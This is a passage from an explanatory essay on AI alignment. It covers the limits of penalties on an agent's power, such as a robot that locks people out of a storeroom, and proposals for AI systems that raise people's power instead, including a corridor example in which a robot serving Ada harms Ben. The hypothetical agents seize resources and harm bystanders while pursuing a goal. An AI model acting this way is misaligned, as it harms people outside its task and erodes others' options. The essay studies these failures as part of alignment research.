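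But the penalty measures only what the agent can do, and people can lose ability without the agent gaining any. Suppose a robot changes the lock on a storeroom and keeps the key. If γ is 0.996 and unlocking the door takes one step, the robot's attainable utility for any goal that requires the storeroom falls by only 0.4%. The people outside may lose everything they kept there. If they never interfered with the robot's use of the room, excluding them brings it no gain that would add to the penalty. The method works best when people's abilities and the agent's depend on the same things, as they did with the crate in the corner. The commenter's point about oxygen on the moon applies here, because removing the incentive to gain power would not remove this cause of harm.

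Even if the penalty works perfectly, it also prevents an agent from gaining power for good purposes. Turner notes that such an agent couldn't secure the future on its own, for example by stopping other groups from building dangerous AI. People could still use it to make paperclips a little more efficiently, and switch it off if they disliked the results.

### Raising people's power instead

Instead of limiting the AI's power, designers could have it increase people's power. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that most catastrophic scenarios involve AI systems that fail to pursue convergent means, such as money and security, on people's behalf. These means are useful for a broad range of values, so an AI could pursue them for someone without knowing exactly what she wanted. Jessica Taylor, another researcher, suggested in 2016 that designers could work out what kinds of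 power an unaligned AI would try to acquire, and then build an aligned AI that acquired the same kinds for its user.

Turner proposed a version in which an AI first observes which of its own attainable utilities rise most over some period. People often arrange their surroundings to suit their goals, such as by setting the table for dinner, so these increases contain information about what people want. The AI would then increase those utilities further. Turner expected a naive version to fail because the AI might pursue some meaningless goal that happened to be getting easier to achieve.

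The recent measures of human power described earlier make the idea more precise, but a robot that maximised a person's empowerment might still block all her goals, as in the example with seven switches. Heitzig and Potham avoid that particular failure by using explicit goals.

Having an AI maximise human power doesn't by itself protect bystanders. Suppose, using Heitzig and Potham's measure for one person's power, that Ada and Ben can each be sure of achieving any one of four goals, so each has 2 bits. A robot that works for Ada could fill a shared corridor with equipment, which would raise her to 16 goals, or 4 bits, and reduce Ben to one goal, or 0 bits. If the robot maximises only Ada's power, it will fill the corridor. If it maximises the sum of their power, it will be indifferent, since the total is 4 bits either way, but it will fill the corridor if doing so gives Ada even one more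 goal.

A designer could forbid the robot to reduce anyone's power, but then it could hardly act, because even taking the last seat on a bus leaves someone else with fewer options. A more flexible rule would need to specify how much the robot may reduce one person's power to increase another's. To write that rule, designers don't have to specify what Ada and Ben want, but they must take a position on what people owe one another.
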